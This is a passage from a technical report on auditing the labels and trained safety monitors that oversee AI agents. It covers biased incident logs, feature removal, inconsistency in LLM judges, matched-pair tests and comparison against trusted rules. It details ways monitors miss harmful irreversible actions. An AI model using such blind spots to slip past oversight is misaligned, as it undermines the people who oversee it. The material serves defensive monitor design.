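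The investigator then chooses groups to compare and checks the scores twice, first against the actual target and then against a measure of the ideal target. Only the second check can reveal label-choice bias. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) also call this bias harder to detect than others. If the scores fail the second check, the organisation retrains on a label closer to the ideal target, collects new data if it has no such label, or stops using the algorithm.

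The procedure also applies to the invented agent from the previous section, whose reviewers stop 90% of harmful irreversible actions. The ideal target is whether an action would do harm if nobody stepped in, the actual label is whether an incident was recorded, and the groups are irreversible and reversible actions. The trained monitor estimates a 1% risk for irreversible actions and 2% for reversible ones. The incident log shows the same rates, so the monitor passes the first check. It fails the second because 10% of irreversible actions would do harm if nobody stepped in.

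### Labels that depend on who gets tested

The second check needs a trustworthy measure of the ideal target, but a count of diagnosed illnesses is also flawed, because a diagnosis enters the record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor orders the right test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data contain measurement errors in both labels and features, and that models can reproduce and even magnify the errors in existing care. A model trained on diagnoses may give positive weights to signs that a person visits doctors often, even if those signs are unrelated to the disease.

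Doctors can also choose the wrong patients to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested many patients whose risk of a heart attack was predictably low, but did not test others whose risk was predictably high. If nobody tests a high-risk patient, the lack of a diagnosis is only weak evidence that the patient is well.

Coots and colleagues describe a way to avoid this problem for diabetes. A national health survey asks people whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with the disease and also tests their blood. A label based only on the question would understate the risk in groups with less access to care. Adding the blood test makes the label a much better measure of who has diabetes.

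Incident logs have the same weakness as diagnoses. A deleted database gets noticed within minutes, but a slow leak of customer records may go on for months, so a monitor trained on the log could learn to predict how noticeable a harm is. The equivalent of the survey's blood test would be carefully examining a random sample of actions, including ones nobody suspected.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a condition for using one imperfect label to check a model trained on another. The condition applies to labels that result from the target, as an incident report results from harm. Such a label is unbiased if it does not depend on the group among cases with the same true value. In the invented log, the label depends heavily on the group, because the log contains all the harmful reversible actions but only 10% of the harmful irreversible ones.

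If a second label meets the condition, a model that is miscalibrated between groups on that label is also miscalibrated on the true target. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because a noisy label can hide a real difference between groups. The data alone can't establish that the condition holds, since that would require the true values, so a team has to argue for it from how people produce the label.

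### When leaving out a feature helps

Sometimes no better label is available, and the team can change only the features. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that the usual advice to include every available feature can fail when the label is biased. That advice assumes that training will ignore useless features.

Let Y be the intended target, L the label, Z the feature in question and X the other features. Suppose that the model predicts L as well as these features allow, and that its prediction is linear in Z for any given X. Leaving out Z does not increase the average squared error on Y, and generally reduces it, if

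Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(L, Z | X) have opposite signs.

This means that, among cases alike in every other feature, Z is positively associated with the target but negatively associated with the label, or the reverse. If the label is just the target plus noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice holds and extra features do no harm.

Their main example is a model that predicts crime from past arrests and neighbourhood, with future arrests as the label. If two people have the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again. But it takes fewer offences to build up a given record where there are more police, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in the future.

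Suppose that neighbourhood has no effect on crime in their equations, and that the other three parameters are each 0.4, the value the researchers use. These parameters are how strongly policing affects arrests, how strongly crime affects arrests, and how much a person's criminal behaviour persists over time. All variables are on a common scale.

| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
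|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the prediction with future arrests | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Correlation of the prediction with future crime | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Adding neighbourhood nearly doubles the correlation with the label and reduces the correlation with the target almost to zero. The fitted weight on neighbourhood is +0.37 with arrests as the label, but it would be −0.08 with crime.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on the synthetic patient data from the cost study. They trained one model on 150 features and another on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic variables. Both used future cost as the label. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

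A team can calculate the covariance with the label but usually not with the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true label for a small sample, or simulating it under a range of assumptions. A designer's stated criterion can also supply the sign of the covariance with the target. A designer who says that irreversible actions are more dangerous, other things being equal, is claiming that Cov(Y, Z | X) is positive. If training gives irreversibility a negative weight and the designers are right, the condition holds and the monitor would work better without the feature. The linearity requirement is met because any prediction is linear in a yes-or-no feature.

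Deleting irreversibility, the invented monitor's only feature, would be a partial repair. The monitor would then give every action the same score, which would raise its AUROC on actual harm from 0.32 to 0.5, still below the hand-built rule's 0.68.

### Features that reveal the group

Deleting a feature achieves little if the remaining features predict it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured how much this matters in seven datasets. They changed some of the training labels for a disadvantaged group from positive to negative and left the test labels unchanged. The invented agent's incident log has the same kind of labeling error.

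The researchers also trained a separate model to predict each person's group from the remaining features. They call features that reveal that group "proxies", a different sense of the word than in "proxy label". In the table, the gap is the advantaged group's recall minus the disadvantaged group's recall.

| Dataset and groups | AUROC for guessing the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of positives flipped | Gap with all positives flipped |
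|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, men and women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income), men and women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| German (credit), over 25 and younger | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas (reoffending), White and Black | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), White and other | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the X-ray and income data, where other features revealed the group, flipping a fifth of the positive labels was enough to widen the gap significantly. In Compas and Folktables, which had the weakest proxies for the group, even flipping every positive label produced no significant change. When the researchers removed the most revealing features one at a time from the income data, the flipped labels had less and less effect.

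Bad labels can still damage a model when the gap between groups stays stable. In Folktables, recall fell for both groups as the share of flipped labels rose. The model could not tell the groups apart well, so it applied what it had learned from the bad labels to everyone. A monitor trained on bad labels with weak proxies could likewise miss more harm of every kind while still treating irreversible and reversible actions equally.

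How much removing features protects a monitor therefore depends on the type of monitor. If the monitor is a formula with nine named features, the team can remove one and check whether the other eight reveal it. A guard model reads the command itself, and the wording of a command that permanently deletes a folder usually reveals that it does so, much as the application texts revealed gender in Isley and colleagues' study. For such monitors, a team has to change the labels or replace the raw text with features scored against a written rubric.

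### Differences between patients and actions

Most of these studies aimed to measure unfairness between groups of people, but classes of actions don't need to be treated fairly. A monitor that flags irreversible actions ten times as often as reversible ones may be doing what its designers want, so the objection by Coots and colleagues to comparing selection rates is even stronger for monitors. The calibration check is more useful because it can show that irreversible actions are more dangerous than reversible ones with the same score.

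Even that check depends on a definition of danger. If the ideal target is the probability of harm, a reversible and an irreversible action should get the same score when each has a 5% chance of doing harm. Designers who also care about how long the damage lasts need a target that includes severity, such as the expected cost of repairing the damage. Otherwise, a perfectly calibrated monitor could contradict their criteria.

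Safety monitors also affect their own evidence far more than the care programme did, because a monitor that blocks most dangerous actions changes most of the outcomes that matter. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out that the programme had noticeably improved the health they were measuring. They could plausibly do so because it enrolled only 1.3% of their sample.

The hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results for the patients whose costs the algorithm predicted, so the researchers could change the label without collecting new data. Agent developers rarely have a second record of what a blocked action would have done, so they have to create one before they can compare labels.

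## Checking what AI safety labels reward

Because creating a second record takes time, a team can first examine the labels it already has. To do this, it describes each labeled case with human-readable features, fits a simple formula to the labels, and compares the fitted weights with its stated criteria. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) published such weights for AI safety labels in *SAFETYANALYST*, but they were building a monitor and had no list of criteria to compare the weights with.

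### The weights in SafetyAnalyst

SafetyAnalyst judges whether a chatbot can safely answer a prompt. A language model lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It grades each effect by likelihood (low, medium or high), by severity (minor, significant, substantial or major), and by whether it would be immediate. A formula then adds up all the effects:

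H = Σ γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(severity) · W(immediacy)

Each W is the weight for that effect's category or grade, and γ discounts delayed effects and benefits. Benefits count as negative, and the system classifies the prompt as unsafe if H is above zero.

The formula has 28 adjustable weights, 16 of them for categories of harmful action such as defamation or self-harm. Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 prompts, half labeled harmful and half benign, from the synthetic dataset WildJailbreak. Training raised the scores of harmful prompts and lowered those of benign prompts, while keeping every weight between 0 and 1.

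The resulting monitor did well on public benchmarks, with an average F1 of 0.81 against 0.72 for WildGuard, the best of the guard models with a full set of results. Its weights are harder to defend. Defamation had the highest weight of any category, ahead of child harm and self-harm. Effects with a likelihood below 30% counted for almost nothing, as did minor effects. All severities above "minor" counted equally. A benefit counted 7.59% as much as a harm.

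The severity weights are the most worrying for designers who care about irreversibility, because the severity grades depend partly on whether a harm can be reversed. A "significant" harm is reversible with significant effort, while a "major" harm is irreversible and catastrophic, yet the fitted formula gives them the same weight. In a worked example about phishing, two financial losses of medium likelihood each add 0.07 to the score, even though one is substantial and the other only significant. Training set each grade's weight relative to the grade above, with a maximum ratio of 1. Without that limit, it might have given a less severe harm more weight than a more severe one.

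### What the fitted weights can show

The weights depend on which prompts are in the sample and how the language model describes them, as well as on the safety values of whoever labeled WildJailbreak, whether people or language models. Li and colleagues therefore overstate what the method shows when they write that the weights measure those values.

Because H is a sum, the weight of a category depends on how many effects the model lists for it. Suppose a typical child-harm prompt produces 30 likely effects and a typical defamation prompt produces five. Defamation then needs six times the weight to reach the same total, even if the labelers consider it far less serious. A category also loses weight if it often comes up in benign prompts, as deception does when someone asks how phishing works. The sample is also small, with about 16 prompts per category if each harmful prompt belonged to only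 one.

The weights on benefits and unlikely harms have a similar explanation. Based on the paper's average counts, the model lists roughly 90 possible harms for a benign prompt, so a formula that gave much weight to unlikely harms would flag almost everything. The model lists roughly 180 benefits for a benign prompt and 200 for a harmful one, so counting benefits does little to distinguish them. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels rewarded helpfulness too little, which may also be true, but a weight of 7.59% does not establish it.

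A better test is to shuffle one feature at random across all the prompts and see how much worse the monitor gets.

| Feature shuffled | F1 on WildJailbreak | F1 on ordinary prompts in WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Likelihood | 76.6 | 82.0 |
| Category of action | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| Severity | 89.1 | 90.7 |
| Immediacy | 89.3 | 90.5 |

Shuffling the categories lowers the score by only one to two and a half points, so the labels barely constrain how the categories rank. The fact that defamation ranks first is therefore weak evidence about anyone's values. It also doesn't contradict any stated criterion, because the researchers had not ranked the categories.

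The result for severity is more serious, because shuffling the severity grades makes almost no difference. Poor grading is an unlikely explanation. Human raters found 70% of the severity grades reasonable, close to the 73% for likelihood, which mattered a great deal. The test is limited because the formula already gave three of the four severity grades the same weight, so shuffling could change a weight only where the minor grade was involved. But the high F1 shows that a monitor can do well on these benchmarks while treating reversible and irreversible harms alike. A team with a criterion about irreversibility could train on such labels, get excellent test scores, and still have a monitor that ignores the criterion.

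### A separate model for each annotator

A single set of weights blends the judgments of everyone who labeled the data. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a small, readable model, called an Annotator Policy Model, to each annotator's labels. Annotators do no extra work and don't have to explain their decisions, which helps because such explanations are often unreliable.

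To build the features, the researchers had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a collection of labeled chatbot conversations. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software marks about ten of these as present in each text. The model of an annotator is either a logistic regression on the concepts or a set of rules that each classify a text as unsafe when certain concepts occur together.

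The researchers first tried this on five language models acting as annotators. On the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, the fitted models predicted between 71% and 83% of the annotators' verdicts on new texts, and about 90% of the dataset's original human labels. The researchers also told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The fitted models correctly showed which topic GPT-4o had been told to treat as safe in each run.

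Oesterling and colleagues then studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to expert labels, and compared the rules of different demographic groups with each other. They found three sources of disagreement.

| Source | Example in DICES | Remedy |
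|---|---|---|
| Operational failure: raters misunderstand the task | Some called a safe reply unsafe because the user had written something harmful | Better instructions, training and quality control |
| Policy ambiguity: the policy leaves a case open | Some called a reply unsafe because it changed the subject or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic | Clarify the policy |
| Value pluralism: raters hold different views of harm | Millennials objected more than older raters when the chatbot met a flat-earth claim with kind words and a change of subject | Deliberate about how the labels should reflect different views |

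A majority vote treats all of these as noise and hides patterns in the disagreement. Most demographic groups had rules that picked out replies the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The fitted models show who disagrees about what, but not why, so somebody has to decide which remedy applies. The right remedy can be unclear because clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values.

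The method needs two changes to find contradictions. First, it needs to allow negative weights. The fitted models let a concept count only towards "unsafe", so if annotators treated irreversible actions as safer, irreversibility would get a weight of zero and the team would miss the contradiction. Second, it needs concepts added by hand, as Oesterling and colleagues recommend. The concepts come from the words in the texts, so the list may include "ammunition" but not "irreversible". For DICES, they added some concepts about behavior, such as whether the chatbot asks a follow-up question.

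*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) takes people's choices between pairs of answers and produces written principles that would explain those choices. These principles can reveal a bias that nobody thought to define a feature for.

### Asking about facts or about violations

A label also depends on what the labeler is asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and rules for forum comments. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people said whether each banned feature was present in an item, and the researchers counted a violation if any was. Another 20 read the code and said whether the item violated it.

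The group that judged facts produced more violations under every code, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. The difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Telling that group what the features were for, such as judging clothes for an office, did not close the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation could hurt someone.

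Models trained on the factual labels were too quick to find violations when measured against the direct judgments. Training on the factual labels reduced accuracy as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For forum comments, changing the labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

This complicates the earlier advice to replace raw text with features that people score against a rubric. A monitor that combines the answers to factual questions may flag more actions than a human reviewer would. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the monitor is meant to do. Balagopalan and colleagues treat direct human judgment as correct, which makes sense for a system meant to reproduce it. But if a team's stated criterion is that every irreversible action needs review, factual labels fit it better, and reviewers err when they give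 such an action the benefit of the doubt.

Mixing the two kinds of label is riskier than using only one. Suppose a team's reversible cases come mostly from a dataset that asked about facts, and its irreversible cases from one that asked about violations. A 15-point gap between the questions would exceed the 8-point difference in harm between irreversible and reversible actions in the invented example, so the weight on irreversibility would turn negative.

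### Labels from language models

A language model can answer the same question about every case and still reward the wrong feature. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared model-made labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar form of address as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree.

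The effect on a trained monitor would be large. Consider a logistic regression fit only to the non-toxic comments that contain either none of these words or at least four, with the group a comment belongs to as its one feature. That feature's weight would be about 2.0 with Haiku's labels, which multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 7.6, and about 0.55 with a single rater's labels.

Overall agreement with people does not reveal the problem. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Yue and Vance had Haiku and Google's Gemma each flag as many comments as the crowd did, and Haiku agreed with the crowd better, with a kappa of 0.31 against Gemma's 0.26. But toxicity rose deeper in reply threads under Haiku's labels, while it fell under the crowd's and Gemma's. Haiku's errors were more common in deeper replies because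 those replies address someone more often. Showing Haiku the comment each reply answered made the false rise larger.

Haiku did not over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, so this bias may not carry over to a chatbot monitor. A monitor could still make the same kind of error with any surface detail that varies with the kind of action, such as command length or the presence of a warning message.

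Some labels from language models also change when a safety policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four small judge models records of agents' work and a written safety policy. They reworded the policy, and three annotators checked that its meaning stayed the same. For one judge, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that change when the judge is rerun. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases under rewordings that should have made no difference.

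Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the judges' verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. That is several times the effect of rewording, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react to cosmetic and meaningful changes with comparable strength. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after a rewording than after a plain rerun, which changed 6.3% of them.

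Purely random label changes would only shrink the weights of a monitor trained on those labels. Rewording the policy could do more harm if it affects the labels for one kind of action more than others. For instance, an exception for actions the user requested matters only for those actions, so its position in the policy could shift the weight the monitor gives to whether the user requested an action.

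The AI company Meta tested nine frontier models in *Jagged Judges* (2026). Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed without any new information, for example after someone added random characters to the instructions. Sustained but scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, mostly away from the correct label. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary data because the researchers selected borderline cases. They also did not test how often people change their minds. Disagreement among the nine models was the best predictor of which verdicts would be unstable, so a team can use it to choose which cases to send to people. Agreement among models is weaker evidence, since all the models in Yue and Vance's study shared the same bias.

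Agreement rates, like accuracy, can look high just because one label is common. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated chatbot answers into five languages and compared the safety verdicts that AI models gave them. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, the model Command A's verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.09. Alpha can also be unreliable when nearly every label is the same, so the researchers advise reporting both numbers. The judges were generally more consistent about violence, where the harm is obvious, than about regulated advice.

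A judge that passes such checks on one kind of data may fail on another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), many judges did little better than chance at matching human labels when the texts came from attacks and models unlike those used to validate the judges.

### Inspecting a label set before training

A team can combine these methods into a check that takes a few hundred to a few thousand cases.

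1. Record who or what made the labels, the exact question they answered and what they could see. Relabel or set aside cases from a source that asked a different question.
2. Turn each stated criterion into a prediction before looking at the labels, such as "other things being equal, labelers mark irreversible actions as dangerous more often".
3. Tag a sample of cases with the features in the criteria. Count how many cases with each feature have the label "dangerous", and collect more if there are only a handful.
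4. Fit a readable model to the labels and allow negative weights. Refit it on random subsets to see how far the weights move, and shuffle each feature to see whether the labels depend on it at all.
5. Repeat the fit for each annotator or source of labels. Decide whether each large difference comes from a misunderstanding, a gap in the policy or a difference in values.
6. If a language model made the labels, rerun it, reword the policy and change details that should not matter. Have other models label the same cases, and send the ones they disagree on to people.
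7. Have experts label a random sample of each kind of action that the criteria mention, including actions labeled safe. Compare the error rates for each kind separately.

The last step would expose the faulty incident log from the earlier example. Suppose experts examine 200 irreversible and 200 reversible actions and judge what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. They should find about 20 harmful irreversible actions, two of which are in the log, and about four harmful reversible ones, all of which are in the log. The experts' judgments would still match the log on 382 of the 400 actions, or 95.5%, but all 18 disagreements would be about irreversible actions.

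## Testing a trained monitor against the stated criteria

A monitor trained on good labels can still violate the criteria, and a high AUROC on held-out labels does not show that it follows them. Held-out labels usually come from the same source as the training labels and repeat their errors. The monitor trained on the faulty incident log had an AUROC of 0.55 on that log and 0.32 on actual harm. Even with perfect labels, AUROC is an average, so it can be high when the monitor fails on every case of a rare kind. Suppose 5% of the dangerous actions in a test set are irreversible. A monitor that ranks those below every harmless action, and all other dangerous actions above every harmless one, has an AUROC of 0.95.

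### Criteria that a monitor can fail

"Irreversible actions need more scrutiny" is too vague to test, so a team has to restate it as a claim about a sign, an ordering or a minimum effect.

| Type | Checkable statement |
|---|---|
| Sign | Making an action irreversible raises its score |
| Ordering | An irreversible action inside the project scores higher than a reversible one outside it |
| Minimum effect | Making an action irreversible at least doubles the odds of "dangerous" (a weight of 0.69 or more) |

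The first invented monitor passes on sign and minimum effect but fails on ordering, as its scores for these two actions showed earlier.

Each statement must also list what stays fixed. If that includes whether a backup exists, the criterion covers only the danger that irreversibility adds beyond that of a missing backup, and the designers may have meant something broader. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models that apply written policies, tests single rules before rules that depend on one another. The same order suits a team's own criteria, since a failure on a single rule is easier to trace. Before seeing any results, the team should also decide how many failures it will tolerate.

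### Intervals and resampling

If the features have names, the team can compare the weights with the criteria directly, but it needs to know how far chance could have moved them. For a logistic regression with one yes-or-no feature, the standard error of the weight is

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases with and without the feature. The 95% confidence interval is the weight plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the faulty incident log, the counts are 20, 1,980, 160 and 7,840, so the weight of −0.70 has an interval from −1.17 to −0.24. With a tenth of the data and the same rates, the interval runs from −2.18 to 0.78. The smaller log can't show whether the monitor meets the sign criterion or breaks it.

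Resampling gives a similar answer and also works for models without a simple formula. The team draws 1,000 actions at random from the smaller log, allowing repeats, refits the monitor, and does this many times. The weight on irreversibility turns positive in about 13% of these resamples. Another 14% contain no irreversible incident at all, so the weight falls without limit, a problem that *mplot* (2015) also notes for logistic models. A resample can also omit a rare feature. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) describes an alternative that prevents this by keeping every case's features and drawing new labels from the fitted probabilities, although the rare feature's few incidents can still disappear.

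Resampling with overlapping training sets can make a weight's sign look more stable than it is. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) refits linear models on 100 random splits, each using 80% of the data for training, and counts how often a weight's sign differs from the sign of its average. The rates range from 0% to 4%, but the training sets overlap so much that, in ordinary regression, the weights vary only about half as much as they would with fresh data. One weight in a student dataset averages −0.20, varies by 0.10 across splits and changes sign in 3% of them. Doubling that variation to account for the overlap gives an interval from about −0.58 to 0.18, so its sign is uncertain.

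Another check is to find the smallest number of cases one would have to drop before a weight reaches zero. *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) develops this check for linear regression. In the smaller log, dropping nine of the 1,000 actions turns the weight positive. In the full log it takes 81 of 10,000, which is still less than 1%, even though the confidence interval there excludes zero. More data narrows the interval but does not make the result less dependent on a small share of the cases.

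Standard confidence intervals are too narrow if software chose the features using the same data. Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, simulated survival data with known weights and used the lasso, a method that drops features by shrinking their weights to zero. Standard 90% intervals contained the true weight only 68% of the time on average. Repeating the selection in every resample of the data raised this to between 87% and 89% but widened the intervals. In real data on 144 breast-cancer patients, the lasso picked four of 70 genes, but the same four came up together in only 0.6% of resamples.

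Of the four causes of contradiction, these checks address only a shortage of cases. They cannot detect bad labels. In the full incident log, for example, irreversibility has a negative weight in nearly every resample because every resample lacks the harms that reviewers prevented.

### Matched pairs

To check a probe, guard model or prompted judge, the team has to test its scores instead of reading its weights. The team writes two versions of an action that differ only in the feature a criterion names, and checks which one scores higher. For example, one version might delete a folder permanently, and the other move it to a bin that keeps files for 30 days.

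Suppose a team writes 200 such pairs and decides beforehand to tolerate wrong orderings in 10% of them. The monitor produces no ties.

| Kind of action | Pairs | Irreversible version scores lower | Share wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing files | 150 | 16 | 11% | 7% to 17% |
| Sending messages | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| All | 200 | 46 | 23% | 18% to 29% |

The monitor fails because even the low end of the overall interval is above 10%. Most of the errors involve messages. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples but assumes that the pairs are independent. Two hundred pairs made from ten templates contain much less information than 200 independent pairs. Even when cases are independent, a small set leaves a lot of uncertainty. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) reports a rate of 67% on 21 cases, which has an interval from 45% to 83%.

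A criterion that ranks one feature above another needs its own test pairs, such as an irreversible action inside the project and a reversible one outside it. The first invented monitor would pass all the single-feature tests for irreversibility and for leaving the project, but it would fail every ranking pair in which the user had asked for both actions or for neither.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) uses a stricter kind of pair to test models on commands to industrial machines. Each of its 15 pairs combines one command with two machine states that call for opposite answers. For example, the rules allow an operator to set a machine's speed to 100 RPM when its protective light beam is clear, but not when something blocks the beam. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct.

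When given only the command, one model allowed everything and another denied everything. Their accuracies on the full set of 50 cases were 34% and 66%, because two-thirds of the cases were unsafe, but neither got any pairs right. After the researchers added the rules and the machine's state, the four models they tested got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. The model that got 0 was still 68% accurate because it denied nearly everything. A team should therefore check that its monitor receives the information a criterion depends on before blaming the training.

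An edit can also change a score for an unrelated reason. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) compared matched edits with control edits to show that several guard models relied on a shortcut that matched a pattern in common training labels. In a test of irreversibility, a control edit would change a command's length or wording without changing its effect. If the control edits change the score as much as the matched edits do, the pairs provide little evidence that the monitor responds to irreversibility.

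Matched pairs can prove that reversals exist, but they can't show how often reversals occur in real traffic, because the team chose the pairs.

### A readable approximation

The team can also fit a readable model to the monitor's verdicts, much as Annotator Policy Models do for a person's labels, and compare that model with the criteria. The readable model is useful only if it usually gives the same verdict as the monitor.

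*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) derived rules from the verdicts of two guard models, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. A language model proposed reasons for each verdict. The method kept the reasons that fitted the words with the most influence on the verdict, then merged similar ones into rules such as "harmful if the text requests a weapon, despite a video-game setting". Across seven datasets, the rules agreed with the guard models in 57% to 98% of cases. The 98% was on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, so a rule that called everything harmful might have done about as well. The rules also did little to help people predict a guard model's verdicts. Nine participants who saw the rules predicted 60% of the verdicts correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

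An approximation can have high overall fidelity and still be wrong about the cases a criterion concerns. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an approximation that is wrong about all of them can still match the monitor 99.2% of the time. The team should measure fidelity separately on irreversible actions, and check that the approximation ranks the matched pairs in the same order as the monitor. These checks still don't guarantee a limit on the monitor's worst behaviour. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) point out that an approximation can provide such a limit only if it stays close to the model on every possible input, and they know of no explanation method that ensures this.

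### Testing for an impermissible outcome

A team may suspect that a monitor predicts the wrong thing altogether, such as whether users dislike a proposal. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, presents a statistical test for this. The team names a permissible outcome, which is a reasonable stand-in for the intended target, and an impermissible outcome, which the model should not be predicting. For a monitor trained on users' approvals, the permissible outcome could be an expert's verdict on harm, and the impermissible one could be a record of whether the user wanted the work done differently.

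1. Turn the model's score into a probability of each outcome, using a separate logistic regression for each, fitted on held-out data. This step is called Platt scaling.
2. For every case i, calculate how wrong each probability was, using log loss or squared error. Let Δᵢ be the loss on the impermissible outcome minus the loss on the permissible one.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the average Δ is zero or less, meaning that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well. The alternative is that the average is above zero.

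The test uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank statistic, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks with their signs:

W = Σ sign(Δᵢ) · rank(|Δᵢ|)

A large positive W is evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcome better than the impermissible one. Failing to reject the null hypothesis is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small. If there are several permissible outcomes, the test ranks all the losses within each case and compares the impermissible outcome's average rank with the average expected from random shuffling.

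Coston's main case is a logistic regression that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and college grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which it predicted less well than any of these three outcomes for 46% of students. It failed for race because it predicted race better than any of the three for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race from an adversary, also failed for race. Both models passed for race when Coston skipped Platt scaling.

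These failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the test favours lopsided outcomes. Coston also tried high family income, which applied to about 8% of applicants. The model barely predicted it, with an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.65 for final grades, yet its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92% of applicants. Platt scaling turns a useless score into the outcome's base rate. Predicting 8% for everyone gives an average log loss of 0.28, while predicting 50% for an evenly split outcome gives 0.69. Race was also lopsided, with 93% of applicants white. The first model's AUROC is separate evidence of a problem, since it was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the grades the model was trained to predict. The second model's AUROC for race was 0.64, and the base rate might explain its failure.

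For a safety monitor, the same flaw makes the test too easy to pass. In the invented example, 3.6% of actions are harmful. If users want 40% of proposals done differently, a monitor that gave every action the same score would have a log loss of 0.16 on harm and 0.67 on users' wishes. With enough cases, it would pass. A fairer test would use a sample in which the two outcomes are equally common.

### The largest departure from a trusted rule

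Wei and colleagues compare a model with a reference that experts already trust, and search for the input on which the two differ most:

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here f is the trained model, f₀ is the reference, and D measures the gap between their outputs. The certification set C should contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely. If a team has stated criteria, its reference can be a hand-built rule that follows them.

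If both are logistic regressions, the search is easy because the gap between their log-odds is a weighted sum of the features. The invented example below compares a trusted rule with a newly trained monitor.

| | Trusted rule | Trained monitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Irreversible | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Outside the project | 1.5 | 2 | +0.5 |
| User asked for it | −1 | −2 | −1 |

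Adding up the negative differences gives the largest gap, −2.5, for a user-requested, irreversible action inside the project. But both methods give that action a probability below 0.05, so neither would flag it. On the probability scale, the largest gap is for an unrequested, irreversible action outside the project. The rule gives it 0.38 and the monitor 0.18, so with a threshold of 0.3 only the rule flags it. The team should therefore choose D based on how it uses the scores.

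Exact solutions also exist for decision trees and for models that sum a separate curve for each feature. For large collections of trees, the method gives upper and lower bounds. Wei and colleagues have no tractable exact method for neural networks. With a guard model, a team can only search a large set of cases, and the largest gap it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum.

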